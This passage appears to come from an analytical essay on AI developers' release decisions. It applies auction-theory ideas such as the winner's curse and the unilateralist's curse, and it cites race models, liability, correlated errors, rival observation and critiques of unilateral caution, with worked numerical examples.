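A developer pays nobody for the right to release, so the profit margin in a first-price bid has no counterpart in the release decision. Competition instead gives the developer a reason to hurry, because a rival may take its customers while it waits.

The winner's curse still occurs in such a race. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies two players who compete to be the first to invest in a risky project that is worth the same to both. Each receives independent signals about the project. The first player to invest learns that the rival has not invested, possibly because the rival has seen bad news. Players therefore want more evidence before they invest, and they invest later when signals are more likely to be private.

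In the threshold model, adding rivals gives each developer a reason to be more careful, but in race models it tends to make each one less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and finds that each one races harder when there are more of them. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

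In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of the firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value. This is worse than an auction with rational bidders, who can always avoid an expected loss by not bidding.

There is some experimental evidence that competition affects caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind drove unsafe choices, although in this game the player who made them also bore the risk.

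### Others bear much of the harm

Unlike an oil company that overpays, an AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm it causes. This need not distort its decision if it also receives only a small part of the benefits. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider a safe system that earns its developer a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C, and an unsafe one that causes harm D. A developer without rivals has the right incentives if it is liable for D/(1 + C), which is a fifth of the harm if C is 4. A developer with less liability will release too readily, even if it corrects perfectly for selection.

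A developer with rivals may go ahead even if a catastrophe would harm it badly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains that a global catastrophe hurts a developer whether the developer or its rival causes it, so the harm appears on both sides of the choice between leading and following and cancels out.

Higher risk can also lead developers to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, with the leader waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. These results conflict because the models differ in what a developer can expect its rival to do if it holds back. If the rival will go ahead regardless, the developer faces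 the same catastrophe either way, so the risk doesn't affect its decision, but if the rival will hold back too, the developer has to weigh the full harm to itself.

Gan separates the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of bearing only part of the added risk. Which effect is larger depends on the scenario. Competition accounts for 65% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule if development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, but only 44% if that chance is 25%.

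### Private gains can outweigh the correction

Profit and prestige are private values, and a small calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose that a developer gains g from releasing its system, whether or not its rival releases too. There are two developers with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, and V again counts only once. At the common threshold T, a developer is indifferent between releasing and holding back:

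g + Pr(X₂ < T | X₁ = T) × E[V | X₁ = T, X₂ < T] = 0.

The probability appears in the second term because the release changes what happens to everyone else only if the rival holds back. The developer receives g whether or not the rival holds back.

| Private gain g | Threshold at ρ = 0 | Threshold at ρ = 0.5 | Threshold at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | −0.22 |
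| 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.41 | −0.66 |

These developers allow fully for selection. But when their errors are independent, a private gain of 0.16 is enough to lower their threshold to zero, where a naive developer with no private gain would set it. That gain is small compared with V's standard deviation of 1. At ρ = 0.9, a gain of 0.05 is enough because the correction for selection is already small.

The table gives the most cautious equilibrium. For any positive g, there is another in which both developers release regardless of their signals. If the rival is certain to release, the harm will happen anyway, so a developer that holds back gives up g without preventing it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, afterwards made a similar argument. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes him as saying that unilateral restraint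 "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

Private gains also differ between developers, so the most eager one may simply have the most to gain. Suppose the developer with the highest sum of signal and private gain releases first. With five developers, independent errors and equal private gains, it overestimates V by 1.16 on average. If the gains vary as much as the errors, the average overestimate falls to 0.82. The release is then weaker evidence of a mistake, but outsiders also have less reason to trust that the developer thought releasing was good for everyone.

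### Developers are not equally well informed

Milgrom and Weber's main theorems assume that bidders are symmetric, meaning that they differ only in the signals they receive. Developers may also differ in accuracy. Suppose V = −2 and two naive developers have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The more accurate developer releases the system 2% of the time and the other 16%, so a harmful release is much more likely to come from the less accurate one.

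Two developers whose signals differ in accuracy should use different thresholds. With μ = −1 and τ = 1, a lone developer should require a signal above 1 if its error has a standard deviation of 1, and above 4 if the standard deviation is 2. When there are several developers, each should still set its threshold where the expected value of release is zero, given that the others, with their different thresholds, have held back.

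The effects of publishing information are harder to carry over from auctions to AI releases. In a working-paper version of their study, Bobtcheff and colleagues find that if firms are symmetric and the winner takes everything, how much of their signals becomes public doesn't affect welfare. If disclosure is asymmetric, policies that promote it uniformly may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

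Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when states learn their rivals' capabilities, they may discover a large gap and compete less, or discover a small one and cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead is very likely to decide the outcome.

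### Developers can watch one another

In the threshold model, all developers decide at once. In reality, one can release first and the others can see what happens. Choi and colleagues model this with two periods, where a firm can release in the first or test its system privately and decide in the second. Their model also includes a correlation between risks, which measures whether the two systems are in fact safe or unsafe together, for instance because they use the same technology. ρ, by contrast, measures whether developers make the same mistakes in judging the systems.

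Suppose that each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe, that a private test detects half of all unsafe systems, and that the correlation between the risks is 0.8. A developer whose test finds nothing should lower its estimate of the risk to 18%. The estimate should then rise to 75% if a rival's system proves unsafe in use, or fall to 3% if it proves safe. Each firm can therefore benefit from letting the other go first, and Choi and colleagues find that too few firms may release in the first period as a result, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. This result relies on their assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which would not hold for an irreversible catastrophe.

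Correlated risks can also start a race. Suppose the risk is still 30%, but testing is perfect. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, an unsafe one costs its developer 3, and a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market if a rival joins later. With perfectly correlated risks, each firm earns 0.35 if both wait and test, and 0.25 if both release immediately. Yet each firm does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does. With independent risks, a firm does better to wait if its rival waits. Correlation makes it more likely that both systems are safe and the firms have to share the market, which makes being first worth more.

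Whether watching helps also depends on how quickly developers can see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop development. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stood still. If they learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms also have little trust in each other's rationality, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their systems' capabilities until deployment.

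The firms in both of these models know how the risk depends on their technology. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* instead gives each of two laboratories private evidence of danger. A laboratory that shares a warning may seem to be exaggerating the danger to slow its rival. The warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Shared methods would make verification easier, but a rival that repeated a flawed test would confirm the mistaken result.

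### Developers do not know the error distribution

The equilibrium results assume that bidders know how their errors are distributed, including how they are correlated. Developers have no estimate of this correlation, ρ, but a wrong guess may lose them little value. If five developers with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1 assumed that ρ = 0.5, they would use a threshold of 0.81. If their errors were actually independent, this threshold would give them an average value of 0.32 per system instead of the best possible 0.33. If ρ were 0.9, it would give them 0.27 instead of 0.29.

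A bias that nobody knows about lowers the average value more. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and the developers use the right threshold for it, but every signal is too high by 1. The average value falls from 0.30 to 0.23, and by about as much if every signal is too low by 1. The developers could correct for the bias exactly by moving the threshold by 1, but they would have to know its size and direction.

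There is some reason to expect the bias to be optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people may never have acquired the ability to take an action because they judged it a bad idea, in which case a vote among those able to act would favour action. Similarly, people who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build may never have founded or joined a company that builds it.

### Doubts about the unilateralist's curse

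Some critics accept the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but doubt that it matters much in practice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often deal with the problem, so individuals do not have to. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because later stages of development exist to catch them. Similarly, an economy benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless.

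The best reply is Armstrong's own list of exceptions where the curse still matters: rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Armstrong writes that future AI belongs to all three. Some checks on AI now exist. Gan describes an accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Later checks help only if they can catch what earlier ones missed, and an auditor may inherit the developer's errors.

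The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that in most areas "the benefits of unilateral action are far larger than the costs". It cites people such as Harriet Tubman, who helped others escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. According to the post, people already face strong pressure to conform, so a principle that discourages acting alone would mostly hold back progress. It adds that those who want to stop an action should give specific reasons why it would be harmful.

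Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done much good in the past. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse brought them closer to the right amount. A commenter on the post adds that new technologies can have irreversible effects, so the historical record may be a poor guide.

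In the threshold model, the post's argument amounts to a claim that μ is positive, which the model allows. If μ = 1, with τ = σ = 1 and independent errors, the best threshold is −1 for a lone developer and −0.10 for each of two developers. Allowing for selection raises the threshold, but it does not make the developers timid, since at least one of them still releases the system about 90% of the time. The model cannot settle whether μ is positive for a powerful new AI system.

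Another commenter on the post argues that if 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, counting heads makes the guru's view look like a broad consensus and anyone who disagrees look like a reckless unilateralist. The shared-error model supports this, since rivals' reluctance is weaker evidence when ρ is high. But a lone optimist may be relying on the same source and reading it more favourably. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which means forming their own views but combining them before making important decisions.

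Whether a system is released depends on how developers combine their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues note that if any one party can block an action, the curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic estimate determines the result. With five developers, independent errors and σ = 1, a naive veto rule would block a system worth +1 in 58% of cases, the same rate at which naive unilateral release would let through a system worth −1.
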